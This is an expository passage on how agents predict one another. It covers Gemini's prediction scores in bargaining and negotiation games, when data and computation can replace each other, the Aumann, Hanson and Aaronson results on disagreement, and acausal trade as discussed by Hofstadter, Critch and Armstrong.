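| Bargaining | 8 | 0.792 | 0.860 |
| Bargaining | 16 | 0.733 | 0.806 |
| Negotiation | 0 | 0.492 | 0.700 |
| Negotiation | 8 | 0.645 | 0.636 |
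| Negotiation | 16 | 0.720 | 0.642 |

In bargaining, observing sixteen games without reasoning raised the score by 0.105, while reasoning without observing any games raised it by only 0.028. In negotiation, the two gains were about equal, at 0.228 and 0.208, but a predictor that had both did worse than one that had either alone. It makes sense that reasoning would help most when Gemini had seen no games, because Gemini can work out from the prices which offers a sensible agent would accept.

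Five targets are too few to conclude much more about reasoning. Without reasoning, Gemini's score in bargaining fell by 0.059 when it saw sixteen games instead of eight. Extra games can't harm an ideal predictor, so the drop is probably due to noise or to long prompts distracting the model. Most of the apparent effects of reasoning are no larger than about 0.08. The evidence for observation is much stronger, since the full test in negotiation covered 33 targets. Shapira and colleagues estimated that running the full test with reasoning would have cost about $235, so settling the question would be inexpensive.

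### When data and computation can replace each other

Suppose a predictor wants to know the probability p that a target accepts a certain kind of offer. If it has seen n such decisions, the expected squared error of the observed frequency is p(1 − p)/n. If it has an imperfect copy of the target, it can simulate the decision m times instead. Let b be the difference between the copy's acceptance rate and the target's. The expected squared error is then roughly

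b² + p(1 − p)/m.

More simulations reduce the second term but not the first. For p = 0.5 and b = 0.1, unlimited simulation leaves an error of 0.01, the same as 25 observations. If b is 0.02, unlimited simulation is as accurate as 625 observations. With an exact copy and the right input, the predictor needs no observations. Computation can therefore replace data to the extent that the predictor already has an accurate model.

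Data can replace computation when situations repeat. A target might take a day to answer a question, but a predictor that saw it answer the same question last week can look the answer up. This works for chess openings but not for the middle of most games, where the position is usually new. Amortised predictors such as GraphCast handle cases in between, where a situation resembles past ones without repeating them exactly.

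A predictor sometimes needs both information and computing power, as when a target chooses its actions with a pseudorandom generator and a secret key. No amount of computing power can reveal the key before the target has acted, and working it out afterward takes more computing power than a realistic predictor has, however many actions it observes. Computation also can't reveal a fact that has left no trace in anything the predictor has seen, such as an opponent's plan to attack only on the last turn.

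### Disagreement without different information

Two predictors with the same data can also disagree because they compute differently. Suppose Alice and Bob have the same model of a target that cooperates 60% of the time, but each has time for only five simulations. Alice sees four cooperations and estimates 0.8, while Bob sees two and estimates 0.4. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.22, so a gap this large is not unusual. Exchanging evidence about the target would not help, because they already have the same evidence, but pooling their simulations gives an estimate of 0.6.

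In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that if two ideal Bayesian reasoners start from the same prior and their forecasts are common knowledge, the forecasts must be equal. Common knowledge means that both know the forecasts, both know that they both know them, and so on. The result holds even if the two have different information, which is the usual explanation for persistent disagreement.

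In 2003 the economist Robin Hanson extended the argument to agents that try to be Bayesians but make computing errors. He treated each agent's estimate as the ideal estimate from its information plus an error, and assumed that the estimates pass some easily computed consistency tests. He showed that such agents can knowingly go on disagreeing about a fact only if they also disagree about an average error across all possible states of the world. That average is the same whichever state is real, so it is a matter of calculation, like a digit of pi, and private evidence about the world has no bearing on it. Alice and Bob would therefore do better to compare their calculations than their evidence. Hanson's argument still assumes a common prior, and people who have not yet heard each other's opinions may differ because they have seen different evidence.

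Aumann's theorem puts no limit on how long agreement takes. In 2005 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proved that two Bayesians with a common prior can, with high probability, bring their estimates of a probability within ε of each other by exchanging a number of bits proportional to 1/ε². For ε = 0.1 this is a constant times 100, however much each of them knows. Aaronson also gave a way for agents with limited computing power to imitate such a conversation, but its running time is exponential in 1/ε⁶. For ε = 0.1 the exponent is proportional to a million, so the computation would be infeasible even though the agents would exchange few bits.

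Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Suppose Alice sees one coin toss, Bob sees another, and each estimates the probability that the coins match. Both say 0.5, so they agree immediately, even though they could be certain of the answer if they shared what they saw.

### Cooperation without any contact

Some writers have asked whether agents could cooperate without observing each other at all. In acausal trade, two agents can never communicate or affect each other. Each tries to work out what the other wants and provide it, expecting the other to do the same. They might live in regions of the universe too far apart for light to travel between them, and neither may have any direct evidence that the other exists.

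The idea of acausal trade grew out of the prisoner's dilemma between similar players. Douglas Hofstadter imagined offering twenty strangers a billion dollars if exactly one of them asks for it. A player who expects the others to reason the same way should ask with probability 1/20, which gives a 38% chance that somebody wins. Each player uses their own reasoning as a model of the others'. Acausal trade extends this to agents with different goals and designs, whose reasoning is much harder to predict this way.

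Suppose each of two isolated agents can give up 1 point to provide something worth 3 points to the other. The second agent exists with probability e. If it exists, it predicts correctly with probability a whether the first will give, and it gives exactly when it predicts that the first will. The probability that the first agent receives something is then e(2a − 1) higher if it gives than if it doesn't. If e is 0.5 and a is 0.9, the difference is 0.4, which is worth 1.2 points, so giving is worthwhile. If a is 0.8, the difference is worth only 0.9 points, and the agent should keep its point.

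The objection to cooperating with an exact copy, that one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's, applies here too. Supporters of acausal trade reply that if an agent backs out at the last moment, a good predictor would have expected it to. The calculation therefore assumes a disputed decision theory and an accurate predictor on the other side. Simple versions of the theory also assume unlimited computing power, so that an agent can consider every program its partner might be running.

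To trade acausally, a bounded agent would have to estimate which partners exist, what they want and how they decide. Andrew Critch, who proved the bounded version of Löb's theorem, argues that agents should write out arguments or proofs about each other to avoid the infinite regress of each simulating the other. But the program that searches for proofs of cooperation has its opponent's code, which an agent in acausal trade would have to guess.

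Stuart Armstrong looked into acausal trade expecting subtle theoretical problems and found mostly practical ones. The trader can only imagine its partners, so its biases affect every estimate. Real agents might be too unusual for anyone to guess, have incompatible goals or ideas of fairness, or be designed not to trade in this way. The partners would also have to agree on how to divide the gains and find a way to avoid extortion. Armstrong adds that a smaller network has fewer contributors and gives each one less reason to contribute. If each agent's contribution is proportional to the number of others, halving a network of 100 agents reduces the total to about a quarter. He allows that there might be so many possible agents that a good deal of trade happens anyway.

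Critch thinks an agent should ask which norms a very wide range of agents would accept on reflection, and follow those, instead of looking for trades with particular partners. His main example is respect for boundaries, such as skins, fences and national borders, which an agent should cross only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. He regards moral philosophy as a rough attempt to find such norms. He doesn't claim that they compel anyone to follow them, and he strongly suspects that AI systems would not discover and obey them automatically.

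Predicting what most agents would accept takes less information than predicting what one unknown agent wants, just as a population's average is easier to predict than a single member's choice. It also takes less computation, since a general argument replaces a separate model of each partner. But the accuracy of the prediction depends on the sample it is based on. Humans know the norms of one species on one planet, and if those norms are unusual, an estimate based on them will be wrong about nearly everyone else. An agent with no contact with others could never discover the error, because it would never observe an outcome to compare with its prediction.
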